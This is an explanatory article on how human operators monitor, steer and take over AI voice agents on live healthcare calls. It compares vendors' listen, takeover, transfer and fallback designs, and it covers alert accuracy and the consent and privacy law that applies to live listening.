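# Human Supervision of AI Agents on Live Healthcare Calls: Listening In, Taking Over, and Whether It Works

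## AI agents on healthcare calls and the people who supervise them

An AI voice agent is software that holds phone conversations and can take actions such as booking an appointment. Hospitals, clinics and insurance firms now use these agents to call patients and to answer their calls. Some systems let a human operator listen to a live call and take it over, on the theory that a person can catch the software's mistakes. Whether this works depends a good deal on how and how soon the operator learns that something is wrong.

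An AI voice agent might call a woman three weeks after her cataract surgery to ask about redness, pain, her vision, flashing lights and floaters. She might answer no to the first few questions, but when asked about flashing lights say, "Well, a little in the evenings, but I think I'm just tired." Flashes can be a sign of a detaching retina, and she can lose the sight in that eye if it is treated late.

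Dora, an AI agent from the British company Ufonia, calls patients three to four weeks after uncomplicated cataract surgery to ask follow-up questions. *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* (Sevgi, Ong and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Ufonia staff, describes the English-language version now running in the NHS. Fixed rules turn the patient's answers into a Pass or a Fail, and a clinician reviews the report after the call. If a patient mentioned seeing flashes, the clinician would therefore become involved only after she had hung up. Another product might raise an alert at the word "flashes" and bring a nurse onto the line while she was still talking. In a third, a nurse would already be listening. With any of these products, both the agent and the human supervisor could miss her remark.

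### How the agent works, and where errors get in

The usual design repeats the same steps at every turn of the conversation. The software first decides whether the patient has finished speaking, which is harder when a television is on in the room. A speech recogniser turns the audio into text. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, uses that text, the conversation so far and the clinic's instructions to produce either the next thing to say or a request to use a tool. A tool is a program that does something outside the conversation, such as looking up free appointments, making a booking, sending a text message or transferring the call. A speech synthesiser then turns the reply into audio.

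The agent has to reply quickly, because people in conversation leave gaps of only a couple of hundred milliseconds between turns. In *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026) describe the agents they build at the company Hippocratic AI, which they want to be audible within about a second. Detecting the end of the patient's turn and finishing the transcript take 150 to 300 milliseconds of that, starting the synthetic voice takes another 100 to 200, and the language model gets roughly 500. Nobody can read and approve a sentence in half a second, so a human supervisor on an ordinary call of this kind does not vet the agent's words before the patient hears them.

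Errors can enter at every step, and the early ones are the worst because the later steps still look reasonable. Mukherjee and colleagues list a misheard medication, a swapped digit in a vital sign, background speech that the software mistakes for the patient's, and an answer cut off in a way that changes its meaning. One-word replies are especially vulnerable, with "no" transcribed as "now" and "five" as "fine". In the cataract call, a healthy patient answers mostly "no".

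Speech recognisers make more mistakes with medical vocabulary. *MedSpeak* (2026), a paper on correcting such mistakes, gives the example of "chorioretinitis", an inflammation at the back of the eye, which a recogniser might render as "chorioamnionitis", an infection around a fetus. On Hippocratic AI's internal test sets, a leading commercial recogniser had a word error rate of about 16% on medical speech and 6.5% on general speech, while the company's own recogniser had a rate of about 8% on medical speech. These are a vendor's tests of its own product, so the gap between medical and general speech is more informative than the exact numbers. In software that writes up consultations, transcript mistakes compound in the finished note and can alter drug names, units or quantities, according to *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026). The same paper cites work arguing that these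 errors most affect people with speech disorders or non-native accents.

The language model can also miss a symptom when the transcript is perfect. If a patient says "a little in the evenings, but I think I'm just tired," the model can treat tiredness as the explanation and move on to the next question on the list. Nothing in the record flags the missed symptom. The risk is higher on long calls because models tend to drop details as a conversation grows.

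Agents also make errors when they use tools. An agent may tell a patient that her appointment is on Tuesday when the clinic's calendar lists it for Thursday, or doesn't list it at all. Hippocratic AI uses a checking program that queries the calendar during the call and corrects any mismatch. Software can check for this kind of error because there is a calendar to compare the booking with, but no database records whether those flashes matter.

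Even the last step can go wrong, because a patient who is hard of hearing may mishear "fifteen" as "fifty", and the transcript will show no error. A supervisor who reads the transcript on a screen also sees every speech recognition mistake as if it were what the patient said, while one who listens to the audio has a chance of hearing the patient's actual words.

### What a mistake costs on different calls

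Low-risk calls include those about appointments, passwords and opening hours. A mistake usually leads to a second call or an empty appointment slot, though a wrong date is more serious when the appointment is urgent. Kayser (2026), in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*, reported that Amazon Web Services (AWS) now has agents that handle such incoming calls on their own. AWS says the agents give no clinical advice and pass a call to staff when the matter is urgent, the patient is frustrated or the patient asks for a person. Temple Health in Philadelphia has used the product since June 2026 to verify patients' identities on thousands of calls a week. At Catholic Health on Long Island, about 5,000 people a month were phoning the help desk for the online patient portal. Becker's Hospital Review's *Eliminating patient hold times* reports that the AI now "contains" 64% of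 these calls, meaning that they never reach staff, though this doesn't show whether the callers got what they wanted.

Mistakes on insurance and billing calls cost money, and can lead patients to put off treatment if the agent explains a bill wrongly. Cedar (2026), which makes a billing agent named Kora, counted nearly 400,000 patient calls in about a year. Vartabedian (2026) reported in *A health insurance agency’s journey from pilot to full-time voice AI agent* that the insurance agency eHealth also turned to voice agents after struggling with call volume. Its call volume peaks during Medicare open enrolment, the yearly period when older Americans choose their cover.

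Patients can be harmed if an agent misses something they say on a follow-up call after treatment. Michigan Orthopedic Center, a practice with 11 surgeons, worked with the vendor IntelePeer on an agent that interviews patients after an operation. Its spine surgeon Clayton Dorenkamp told TechTarget in *Agentic AI meets specialty care* that he was asking the AI only for better information, not for anything that requires a decision: when the surgery was, where the neck pain is, whether there is trouble breathing or swallowing. That limit is sensible, but gathering information is harder to separate from making decisions than it sounds, because an agent that accepts a vague answer without asking a further question has in effect decided that the answer was good enough.

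Errors matter most in symptom triage, because the purpose of the call is to separate urgent cases from the rest. The dangerous mistake is under-triage, which means giving a patient's condition a lower urgency than it clinically deserves. *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reported in December that the institute was extending a voice agent to all eight of its North Carolina sites, after a pilot in which the share of calls going directly to triage nurses fell by nearly two-thirds. *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload* (Yesil, 2026) gives the drop as 75% to 26%. It adds that a low-grade fever in someone on chemotherapy can signal a life-threatening infection, and that a fall in nurses' call volume does not show that the agent detects the fever.

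These categories overlap. Erin Palm, the medical lead at the voice-agent company Infinitus (2026), points out that a patient who phones for a prescription refill may be having a clinical crisis. Some vendors now combine the categories on purpose. Hippocratic AI (2026) sells a single agent that handles appointment requests, questions about lab results, billing problems and care instructions in one conversation. A clinic that supervises only its "clinical" line therefore relies on patients to know which line they need.

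The figures for overall scale also come from the companies, and their units are inconsistent and unclear. Hippocratic AI claims more than 200 million "live patient interactions". In April 2026, Mukherjee and colleagues reported more than 115 million interactions for the company and, in the same abstract, more than 10 million real patient calls, so an interaction is apparently much smaller than a call. Infinitus counts more than 100 million minutes instead. If the companies' counts can be trusted at all, the calls number in the millions.

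BCG's *Transforming patient access centers with AI* (2026) estimates that 40% to 50% of calls to appointment and access centres will still need a human in the near term. That is roughly consistent with AWS's report that health systems describe up to 60% of patient calls as routine, though AWS sells the technology and BCG has health systems as clients.

### Four arrangements under one name

"Human in the loop" can refer to at least four arrangements, and they would do very different things for the woman with the flashes.

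A human can approve an action before the agent takes it. LiveKit's vendor guide, *Human in the loop voice agents*, describes a blocking design in which the agent pauses during the call until someone decides. *Operators and Escalation*, the documentation for Amigo's voice-agent product, treats approving a proposed "write" (a change to a record) as separate from taking over a call. Approval can stop a wrong booking or refill, but it doesn't help when the agent fails to ask a question, because there is no action to approve.

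In listen mode, a human operator hears the call live but is muted, while the agent keeps talking to the caller. The software does not need to detect problems, because the operator hears the call at the same time as the agent. This works only if the operator is paying attention and there are enough operators to cover the calls.

Alternatively, the system can bring in a human through escalation, the general term for any request for a person to become involved in a call. The patient may ask for a nurse, or the software may detect that one is needed. Hippocratic AI's agents, which the company says neither diagnose nor prescribe, hand the patient to a nurse mid-call when they detect such a need, and IntelePeer (2026) promises immediate escalation of "red-flag" symptoms. The person who responds may receive a transferred call or perform a takeover, in which the operator speaks to the caller and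 the agent goes silent. One nurse can in principle cover many calls this way, but if the agent has attributed the flashes to tiredness, no alert goes out and the nurse has no reason to check the call.

Finally, a human can review the call afterwards, as clinicians do with Dora's reports and the physicians in Michigan do with their agent's summaries. A reviewer has time to think and can phone the patient back, but she depends on what the report contains and may read it hours after it would have helped. The delay may not matter much for a mild wound problem.

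Products combine these arrangements freely, so readers can tell very little from the phrase alone about how safe a call is. It is more useful to know who or what has to spot a problem, and whether the patient is still on the line when that happens.

### Terms for how supervision goes wrong

Researchers who study how people oversee machines have named three ways the overseers fail. One is automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its risk of error warrants and so missing its failures. For example, an operator who has heard two hundred faultless cataract calls might answer her email during the next one and miss the patient's remark about flashes of light.

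Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice or failing to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, a clinician might see "Pass" at the top of a report and close the case, even though the report includes the patient's answer about the flashes. An operator might hear that answer live and stay muted because no alert appeared.

Vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's ability to detect rare signals the longer they keep watch. An operator who would catch a remark ten minutes into her shift can miss the same remark after two hours of listening. This can happen even if she is suspicious of the agent, because she is worn down.

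Alerts are measured by their sensitivity, the share of true problems they flag, and their specificity, the share of harmless cases they leave unflagged. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 follow-up calls and ten of the patients have a problem that needs a nurse now. If the alert goes off for nine of those ten, its sensitivity is 90%. If it also goes off on 50 of the 990 harmless calls, for example because a patient mentions camera flashes at a wedding, it leaves 940 unflagged and its specificity is about 95%.

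Both figures sound good. The nurse, however, receives 59 alerts, of which nine are real. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that turn out to be true problems, and here it is about 15%, so when her screen lights up the odds are more than five to one that nothing is wrong. The general formula, with prevalence standing for the share of calls that contain a true problem, is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

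Low prevalence is the main reason that alerts are often false. If the same alert, with the same sensitivity and specificity, were used on a line where one caller in 1,000 has an urgent problem, its positive predictive value would fall below 2%, or one real emergency in about 57 alerts.

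## How an operator is alerted, listens in and takes over

An alert helps the woman with the flashes only if a person sees it, finds her call and joins while she is still on the line. The voice-agent vendor Amigo describes these steps in public documentation that it rewrote several times during 2026. The versions from March to September differ on points patients would notice, such as whether the patient waits on hold while the agent talks about her. They describe how Amigo intends the product to work but include no measurements of how well it works.

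### From the alert to the operator's screen

If her call runs on Amigo's platform, her remark may set off an escalation, though this is far from certain. In June, Amigo described two types of escalation. In a soft escalation, the default when a patient had simply asked for a person, the agent notified the operators and kept the conversation going. In a hard escalation, the default for safety rules, the agent finished its sentence, stopped speaking and waited. A short silence is probably better than a language model improvising about a retina. Amigo's September page no longer has the two types, and each organisation writes its own policy into the agent's instructions.

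On 9 April 2026, according to the release notes in its *Web Platform*, Amigo added an alert sound, on-screen messages that pile up until the operator dismisses them, and browser notifications that appear even when the console is in a background tab. It also added a badge to each escalated call showing the reason: safety, high risk, a distressed caller, or an agent stuck in a loop. The September documentation mentions none of these alerts and describes only a "critical spotlight" on the most urgent call in a queue. The alerts may still exist, but if they don't, nothing would alert an operator who looks away from the queue.

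In June the queue listed every active call in order of urgency, with the caller's name, the wait, the number of turns so far, the caller's apparent emotion and a risk score. By September, Amigo was ranking calls by their escalation data, or by waiting time if they had none. If the agent has attributed the woman's flashes to tiredness, her call has no escalation data and moves up the list only as her waiting time increases. An operator with time to spare could still open it, since operators choose which calls to open.

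Google's tool for supervising virtual agents scans every conversation but shows supervisors only the ones it flags, according to Google Cloud's *User guide*. It assigns these calls in turn to supervisors who have clicked a button to make themselves available. Supervisors therefore don't have to search a long list, and one supervisor is responsible for each flagged call. But if the software fails to flag a call that is going wrong, no supervisor will come across it.

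In Amigo's June version, the software wrote a briefing when an operator opened a call. It covered what the caller needed, her background, the level of risk, the problems so far, suggested next steps and any earlier calls. Amigo promised that the operator could read it in seconds. But any errors in the transcript, or made by the model that summarises it, end up in the briefing. If the summary gives tiredness as the explanation for the flashes, the nurse joins the call with the agent's mistake already in mind. The September page lists no briefing. It lists the caller's identity, the service she is using and the live transcript, which takes longer to read but is closer to what she said.

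### Joining with the microphone off

Amigo places the caller and the agent in a conference call, which the operator joins as a third participant. No tone or announcement plays when the operator joins. Amigo said in March that this "is not a call transfer", so the caller stays on the same call and hears no hold music. The conferencing system receives each participant's sound separately and mixes what the others hear. Amigo mutes a listening operator inside the phone system, so the caller hears nothing from the operator's end even if the operator's handset is live.

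In the spring, an operator could join a call by phone or through a browser. To connect them by phone, the platform rang the operator's number and added them to the conference when they answered. To connect them through a browser, the console requested a temporary access token, registered the operator for that call and connected their headset over WebRTC, a standard for live audio on the web. The May copy of Amigo's *Operators*, a guide for software developers, recommended the browser for real-time monitoring because the sound arrived with less delay.

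By September Amigo had dropped the browser route. Operators now use the console for the controls and transcript, and listen by phone. Amigo had described the phone route as slower but gives no reason for choosing it. A nurse therefore needs a reachable number on file and has to answer the phone before hearing anything, and a poor mobile signal can spoil the audio.

Only one operator can be on a call. A colleague who tries to join gets an error message, and a second click by the same operator does nothing. This prevents two nurses from advising the patient at once, but it also stops the first nurse from quietly adding an ophthalmologist for a second opinion. Contact centres staffed by people have similar rules. According to Webex's *Monitor agents on a call*, a supervisor cannot break into a call that another supervisor is already monitoring. According to Retell AI's *Live Monitoring*, any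 number of people can listen to the same call on the company's voice-agent platform, but only one can take it over.

The agent's timers keep running while the operator listens. If the patient falls silent, the agent checks in after 10 seconds and again after another 20. After a third silence of up to 40 seconds, it says goodbye and hangs up. A nurse who suspects the patient has fainted has a little over a minute to step in.

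### Steering the agent by text

A listening operator can correct the agent without speaking to the patient. The operator types an instruction, the platform interrupts the agent, and the language model takes the instruction into account in its next reply. Amigo gives the example of reminding the agent to ask for an insurance ID before confirming an appointment. In the cataract call, a nurse might type, "Ask when the flashes started and whether she has new floaters."

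When another system sends the agent a fact, such as confirmation that an appointment has been booked, the platform holds it until the agent finishes speaking. The platform interrupts the agent to deliver an operator's instruction, on the reasoning that instructions quickly become less useful. The transcript records which operator sent each instruction.

Guidance is attractive because it takes the nurse only one sentence and leaves the call otherwise undisturbed. However, the message may not arrive. Amigo warned in September that the system can report delivery as queued or failed, and advised developers to check that status before assuming the agent received the instruction. The model may also receive the instruction but follow it badly, for instance by asking about floaters in a way that invites another "no", so the nurse has to keep listening.

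Supervisors of human call staff have long had equivalent controls. Microsoft Teams gives them four steps, which they must take in order: monitor the call silently, whisper to the employee without the caller hearing, barge in so that all three can talk, and take over. Amigo's listen mode, guidance and takeover match monitoring, whispering and taking over. Amigo has no equivalent of barging in, where supervisor and employee work on the problem together with the caller, because its agent falls silent as soon as the operator can speak.

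Retell AI's users cannot whisper to the agent by voice either, but they can use its API to add text to the conversation and prompt the agent to act on it. The prompt has no effect while the caller is speaking, so the agent doesn't talk over the caller.

### Taking over and handing back

In the spring and early summer, Amigo described the switch from listen mode to takeover as instant. The September version requires explicit confirmation first, which takes a moment but guards against an operator going live with a patient when they meant only to listen.

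Speech has a fixed order of priority: an operator who has taken over, then the caller, then the agent. The agent stays quiet after an operator takes over. Otherwise, it is supposed to stop when the caller talks over it, although by September Amigo conceded that quiet speech or background noise might not be enough to stop it. The operator and the caller can still talk at the same time. In the May guide's flowchart, the software checks for the operator's speech first and, if it finds any, labels the speaker as the operator. If a patient says "yes, since Tuesday" while the nurse acting as operator is asking the next question, the patient's answer could therefore be labeled as the operator's or lost.

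Amigo's documentation has changed most in its account of what the silenced agent does in the background. From March to July, Amigo muted the agent's voice but left its "processing loop" running so that it could resume at once. The pages from those months don't specify whether the agent could also still use its tools, for example to book a routine appointment that the nurse was telling the patient not to make. By September, the platform had switched to suspending the agent's turn processing during a takeover and only capturing what the two people say. This design is more cautious because muting the agent stops only what the patient can hear.

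While the operator talks, a separate speech recogniser transcribes the operator's audio, and the platform stores the words as the operator's turns in the call record, beside the caller's and the agent's. When the operator returns to listen mode or leaves the call, the agent resumes the conversation with those turns as context. In June Amigo promised that the agent would resume with "full context" and no loss, but in September the company said only that the record includes the operator's turns "when transcription succeeds".

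The weaker promise is more believable, because speech recognition makes mistakes with nurses' speech as well as patients'. Suppose the nurse tells the woman to go to an eye emergency department tonight, then hands her back to the agent to finish the call. If the recogniser garbles that sentence, the agent may remind her of her check-up in two weeks, and the more recent of the two instructions she has heard would be wrong. A nurse who has given urgent advice would do better to end the call personally, or at least to stay in listen mode until the agent has said goodbye.

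Retell AI avoids the problem by having no handback, so a takeover stops the agent for the rest of the call. The live transcript pauses while the human talks. The call ends when either side hangs up, and the software warns an operator who tries to close the browser tab that this will cut the caller off. It also requests microphone access before it stops the agent, so that a refused permission doesn't leave the patient with nobody on the line. But the nurse has to finish everything, including the routine questions, and the record has no transcript of the part of the call that most needed a human.

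Google's supervisor tool has no takeover of this kind either. A worried supervisor clicks "Transfer to agent" ("agent" here means a member of staff). The virtual agent then tells the caller that it is fetching a person, and the system sends the call to a phone number the organisation has preset. The person who answers may not be the supervisor who noticed the problem.

Amigo's platform logs each step. It records four stages of an escalation: requested, connected, handed back and completed. A separate audit log records when an operator joined, changed mode and left. The platform files these events under both the call and the operator, so a manager can look up everyone who joined one patient's call or every call that one nurse handled. The stages also give a response time and a handling time. Anyone using the response time should first check what it measures, because the May guide defines "connected"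 inconsistently. Its diagram marks a call as connected when the operator joins, but its table does so when the operator "joins and takes over". If a nurse listens for two minutes before taking over, the response time is two minutes longer under the table's definition.

The main changes in Amigo's documentation over the year were these:

| | March and May | June | July (developer guide) | September |
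|---|---|---|---|---|
| How an operator joins | Phone or browser | Phone or browser | Phone or browser | Phone only |
| Switch to takeover | Instant | Instant | Instant | After confirmation |
| Silenced agent | Keeps processing | Keeps processing | Keeps processing | Suspends turn processing |
| Caller during a warm transfer | Not described | Hears the briefing | Not described | Waits on hold |

Amigo's own pages were also inconsistent. By 25 July, its documentation index described operators working from "Runs", a new combined list of interactions. Three days later, its developer guide, *Operators*, still described joining from a dashboard or an escalation queue. The guide may have lagged behind the product, or the company may have removed the browser route only in August. Either way, a clinic that used the July guide to train its nurses on headsets would have had to retrain them by September,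 and anyone who needed to know what a muted agent was doing could have got two different answers from Amigo.

### Passing the call to someone else

In a takeover, the agent stays in the conference and can return to the conversation. In a transfer, the caller goes to another person, often at an outside number such as a clinic's front desk, and the agent normally leaves. A cold transfer connects the caller immediately without explanation, while in a warm transfer somebody briefs the new person first.

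In June, Amigo's warm transfer took place with the patient listening. The agent dialled the operator into the conference and summarised the situation, the patient's background, an assessment of her risk and the recommended actions. The company argued that the patient would know the operator had been briefed and would not have to repeat herself. This argument has some merit, because a patient who hears the summary can correct it afterwards. But she would also hear a synthetic voice read out her medical background and assess her risk, possibly on speakerphone with her family in the room.

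By September, Amigo had changed the handoff so that the caller no longer heard the briefing. The platform puts the caller on hold, dials the destination and waits until its software classifies the answering party as human. The agent then gives a short introduction, and the platform takes the caller off hold before removing the agent. If taking the caller off hold fails, the agent stays in the call so that she isn't left alone. The company no longer promises that the person who answers will receive the full transcript, the patient record or a risk assessment.

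This brings Amigo closer to ordinary practice. Twilio's *Warm transfer* describes the same pattern between two human employees, who confer on a separate "consult call" that the customer cannot hear. LiveKit, whose software many developers use to build voice agents, uses two virtual rooms. *The human-in-the-loop (HITL) pattern for voice agents* (Hall, 2026) explains that the caller hears hold music in one room while an AI transfer agent briefs the supervisor in the other. The software then moves the supervisor into the caller's room, and both AI agents leave. LiveKit can also hand the call back to an agent after the supervisor hangs up, but the developer has to program the agent to detect that no supervisor remains and to switch its own audio back on.

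Because the briefing is private, the patient can't correct it. If the agent tells the nurse that the patient "reports fatigue", the nurse will learn about the flashes only by asking the patient to start again. Hall calls having to repeat oneself the most common complaint about escalation and treats it as a fault to eliminate. That is right for a shipping query, but on a clinical call, a nurse who asks "Tell me in your own words what you've been seeing" is checking the summary, which may be worth the extra minute.

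A cold transfer is faster but fails more easily. On telli, another vendor's voice-agent platform, the agent disconnects immediately, and if nobody picks up, the caller hears ringing indefinitely because the agent cannot return. Amigo reserves cold transfers for destinations where a briefing would make no sense, such as an automated menu, a voicemail box or an emergency line. It also delays any transfer until the agent has finished its goodbye, and cancels it if the patient interrupts or an operator joins in the meantime. A patient who remembers the flashes during the goodbye can therefore still tell the agent.

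Handoffs sometimes fail in working products. Google Cloud's *Contact Center AI Platform release notes* list a fixed fault that had left callers stuck with the virtual agent after a handoff to a human failed to complete. Another fixed fault had trapped callers in a loop of automated menus when somebody cancelled a warm transfer to an overfull queue. The notes don't give the number of calls affected, but these faults show that an agent can escalate a call without a human answering it, so a clinic should track both escalations and human answers.

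### Making the agent wait for a decision

An agent can also pause for a human to approve an action, which requires much less of the human than taking over. In the version Hall describes, the agent first assesses whether the action is risky enough to need permission, then writes a proposal giving the action and the reason for it. The human can approve, reject or change the proposal. For example, if a patient asked to delay her post-operative check by a month, the agent could ask her to hold while a nurse reviewed the request. Hall suggests requiring approval for every high-risk action and for a sample of 5% to 20% of low-risk ones, to catch unexpected errors.

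The patient is on the line while this happens. Hall estimates that a reviewer with a good summary, the transcript and the patient's history needs 10 to 30 seconds, but gives no data for the estimate. Amigo decided in July not to require real-time human approval on voice calls because that step "would stall a live call", according to its *Archive* of release notes. The same release gave the agent all of its tools for the whole call, whereas the previous version had unlocked them stage by stage. In place of real-time approval, Amigo relies on the agent's instructions, the organisation's choice of which tools to provide, and a check for duplicate actions. Organisations can separately use a review queue for proposed changes to outside clinical systems.

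Twenty seconds is a very long silence in a conversation where people expect replies within one second. But it is a short delay before cancelling an urgent appointment, and patients are used to hearing a receptionist say "let me just check that". LiveKit's approach looks like the better choice for actions that are hard to reverse, provided a reviewer is actually available, but the wait would be far too long for confirming an address.

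### Telling the patient that someone is listening

In listen mode, a nurse may be listening to a patient who believes she is talking only to a machine. People sometimes tell software things they would not tell a person, or would phrase differently to one, so the patient might reasonably want to know that someone is listening.

In March, Amigo wrote that the caller "does not know the operator is present". In September it added that organisations remain responsible for any disclosure that policy or law requires, but the software still makes no announcement. Retell AI describes its listening as "silent and hidden", and Google Cloud's *Calls* describes a Monitor function, in software for human-staffed contact centres, that neither the caller nor the employee will notice. If a clinic installs such a product without writing its own notice, callers will not be told that someone may be listening.

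Two bodies of American law bear on this. The first is wiretapping law. The federal Wiretap Act restricts using a device to acquire the contents of a call, so it can cover live listening even when nothing is recorded. The Act allows listening when one party to the call consents, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. When a hospital supervises human staff, the employee on the phone can be the consenting party. With an AI agent, the natural reading is that the hospital itself is the party and consents to its own nurse listening. Synthflow, a voice-agent vendor, claims that the AI agent itself "counts as a participant" in one-party states, but this is a seller's interpretation of a 1968 law, and a hospital shouldn't base its policy on it.

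Some states require everyone's consent. Synthflow lists California, Florida, Maryland, Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and Washington, with Michigan and Illinois as uncertain or partial cases, and advises following the stricter law when either end of the call is in such a state. California's statute expressly covers eavesdropping as well as recording when the conversation is confidential, and a call about someone's eyesight after surgery surely can be. In *Kight v. CashCall* (2011), a California appeals court held that the statute can apply when a company's supervisor secretly listens to a customer's call with one of its employees. The case concerned human staff, but a nurse who silently joins an AI agent's call is in a very similar position.

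The usual remedy is a notice at the start of the call. Vonage, a telephony company, distinguishes active consent, in which the caller agrees aloud or in writing, from passive consent, in which the caller hears the notice and stays on the line. The notice has to come before the conversation it covers, so an agent has to mention a possible listener before it asks about pain, vision and flashes. A hospital that phones patients on their mobiles may not know which state they are in, so the simplest approach is to give everyone the notice that the strictest state requires.

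Many notices mention only recording. Vapi's *Recording Consent & Compliance Management* (2025) describes a built-in step in which a voice agent tells the caller that the call may be recorded for quality purposes and the caller says "I agree". A patient who agrees to that hasn't been told that a person may be listening live or may start speaking to her. A fuller notice could still be short: "I'm an automated assistant. A member of our clinical staff may listen to this call or join it, and we record it."

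Patients can also decline to be recorded. In Microsoft's contact-centre software (Microsoft, 2026), a caller who declines continues without recording or transcription, and the system carries that choice over to the human who takes the call. This respects the patient's choice but would make live supervision like Amigo's difficult, because the operator reads a transcript to understand the call and the agent relies on one after a takeover. A clinic has to decide beforehand whether patients who decline will speak to the agent or go straight to a person.

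The second body of law is HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. A hospital may use patient information for treatment, payment and its own operations, which include quality checks and staff training, without asking for specific permission. A nurse may therefore join a call to help the patient, and a manager may listen to assess the agent. But HIPAA does not displace stricter state laws, so a hospital can comply with it and still break California's rule on eavesdropping.

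HIPAA is stricter about who gets access and how much they hear. Its "minimum necessary" standard largely exempts information shared with a clinician for treatment, but it applies to quality monitoring. A hospital should therefore not let every employee with a login browse live calls. A vendor that handles patient information for the hospital must sign a contract to protect it. HIPAA's security rules also require organisations to control and log access to electronic records, including recordings and transcripts.

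The products differ in how readily they fit these duties. Speechify's *Live operations APIs for monitoring and intervention* describes separate permissions for listening, taking over and ending a call, so a quality reviewer could hear calls without being able to interrupt them. Retell AI grants all three permissions together, by default to administrators and software developers, who may not be the right people to hear about a patient's symptoms. Its option to remove personal details works only after the call ends, so anyone monitoring a live call hears them. The company also warns that anyone with a sufficiently privileged access key can take over an ongoing call if they know its ID.

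## What happens when no operator is free

Suppose the agent does recognise the flashes as a warning sign and asks for a nurse, but every nurse is busy with another patient. The system then needs a fallback. The agent can carry on more cautiously, keep the patient waiting, promise a callback, send the call to an outside number, tell her to seek emergency care, or decline to go on. Any of these can fail, often without the patient realising at the time.

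### The fallbacks and how they fail

According to Amigo's *Runtime Safety*, as it stood in May, an agent that found no operator available would normally continue cautiously, asking the caller to confirm things more often. This works for a doubtful date or a misheard surname, because the patient knows the right answer. But she doesn't know what the flashes mean. If the agent asks, "So it's only in the evenings, when you're tired?", she will probably agree, and the transcript will look more reliable without being more correct.

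Waiting is more bearable when the agent keeps talking, as Amigo's did in a soft escalation. A clinic could also program a step that waited for a human's approval. Amigo's *Voice Agent*, a developer guide stored in May, limited the agent to "empathetic small-talk" during that wait. Small talk can fill half a minute, but a patient who has just described a worrying symptom will find five minutes of it strange. Under the same guide, the agent was to escalate if a call with an unhappy caller had lasted ten minutes and it couldn't resolve the problem, but that doesn't help a caller whose first escalation is still unanswered.

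The scheduling tool in Amigo's May guide created a task for the AI agent to make the callback, although a patient who is promised one will probably expect a nurse to ring. The task included the reason for the call, a priority from 1 to 10, the hours in which the system could dial and a limit on retries. This is a sensible way to rearrange an appointment. But the woman with the flashes, whose call the software could not handle alone on Friday evening, may get a call from the same software on Monday morning, still without a nurse.

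The callback may also never happen. The patient may not answer an unfamiliar number, and the retries may run out. The model may tell her to expect a call without using the tool that schedules one. Amigo warned in its guide about the same problem with transfers, which happen through the telephone system and "not through words alone". If the clinic keeps its callback list in another system, the request has to reach that system too. Amigo cautioned in September that its standard automatic delivery makes at most one attempt, so a failed delivery can remain unresolved until someone at the clinic notices. For an urgent symptom, a callback needs a named nurse, a deadline and a rule for what to do if the patient doesn't pick up.

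Forwarding the call to an outside number helps only if someone answers there. ServiceTitan, which makes software for plumbers and other tradespeople, described this problem in *Ensure escalated Voice Agent calls reach the right person or department*. Its voice agent forwarded a caller to the only number the business had configured, nobody answered, the call went to voicemail and the caller hung up. ServiceTitan responded by letting the agent choose among several numbers based on the conversation. That should send more callers to the right department, but their calls will still go unanswered if nobody there is available.

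Amigo's September version handles an unanswered warm transfer better. If the call reaches voicemail or a fax machine, or if nobody picks up in time, Amigo returns the caller to the agent. The caller still hasn't reached a person, so the clinic needs a second fallback. The software also can't tell whether the person who answers is suitable, so it could connect a caller who needs an ophthalmic nurse to a receptionist. Clinics that set up forwarding in the spring also have reason to check their configuration, because the fallback rules have changed. In May, forwarding could use a fallback number set for the whole workspace. By September it no longer inherited that number, and an agent whose service had no forwarding configuration of its own could not transfer calls.

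Emergency instructions need no staff, so the agent can give them even at three in the morning. But the patient has to act on them alone, and the agent cannot check whether she did. "If this is an emergency, hang up and dial 911" is also a poor instruction for the patient seeing flashes, who needs an urgent eye examination rather than an ambulance and may not think of a few flickers as an emergency. The agent is much more likely to help if it gives her the eye clinic's name and number and tells her how soon she should be seen.

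Finally, the agent can decline to continue. This prevents bad advice, but a patient who hears "I can't help with that" may conclude that her symptom doesn't matter, so refusal alone is a poor fallback for anything clinical. A better plan for urgent symptoms is to give specific instructions immediately, in case the line drops, and then arrange a prompt call from a nurse.

### Who has to write the fallback

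In May, Amigo supplied a default for escalations that found no operator. Its platform logged the event, made the agent more cautious and flagged the conversation for later review. If the agent's confidence in its understanding of the call was low, the platform also offered to have someone call back. Amigo's *Operational Safety* had already included that offer in April.

Under this default, the agent offered a callback when it was confused, not when the patient was in danger. An agent that couldn't follow a question about insurance would offer one, but if it recognized a red-flag symptom, the default provided only the log, the extra caution and the review, unless the clinic's instructions added something more. Amigo also gave no deadline for the review. The review queue was partly a tool for adjusting the alerts, so a reviewer could open the call the next afternoon and still be using the queue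 as intended.

By September, Amigo had removed the default. It now requires the clinic to define what happens when no operator is available, and suggests a transfer number, a callback process, an emergency instruction or a limited refusal. It warns customers not to assume that the platform will page a clinician or create an item for review. Amigo also dropped the separate monitoring system that looked for dangerous topics, so if the clinic forgets to write an instruction, nothing independent of the agent makes up for it. A program still compares the agent's replies with its rules, but it only records what it finds and does not change the call.

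The safeguards before launch are also looser. In May, Amigo described safety tests that every new version had to pass, with no way to override a failure. In September, test results no longer blocked a release automatically, although Amigo advised customers to test every escalation path and confirm their staffing and fallbacks first. A clinic could therefore launch an agent with no working fallback. The simplest precaution is to set every operator to offline, phone the agent, describe an urgent symptom and listen to what happens.

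The September documentation is at least clear about who is responsible. A clinic that read the May version could reasonably have believed that Amigo had handled the problem, when much of what Amigo had provided was a record to consult later. But a small practice may have nobody who knows how to write a clinical fallback, and practices with few staff are the most likely to run out of operators.

### An agent that goes silent and waits

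Until May, every escalation on Amigo's platform suspended the agent at once, and Amigo acknowledged in its release notes that this could leave the caller in silence until an operator joined. With soft escalation, the agent by default kept talking to callers who had simply asked for a person, but a detected crisis still silenced it, so a patient who mentioned suicide could hear nothing until an operator joined. Also in May, Amigo told developers that if part of the system failed, the call should continue with "the next-best behavior, never silence".

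Silence may still be safer than letting a language model improvise with a suicidal caller, but only if a human arrives within seconds.

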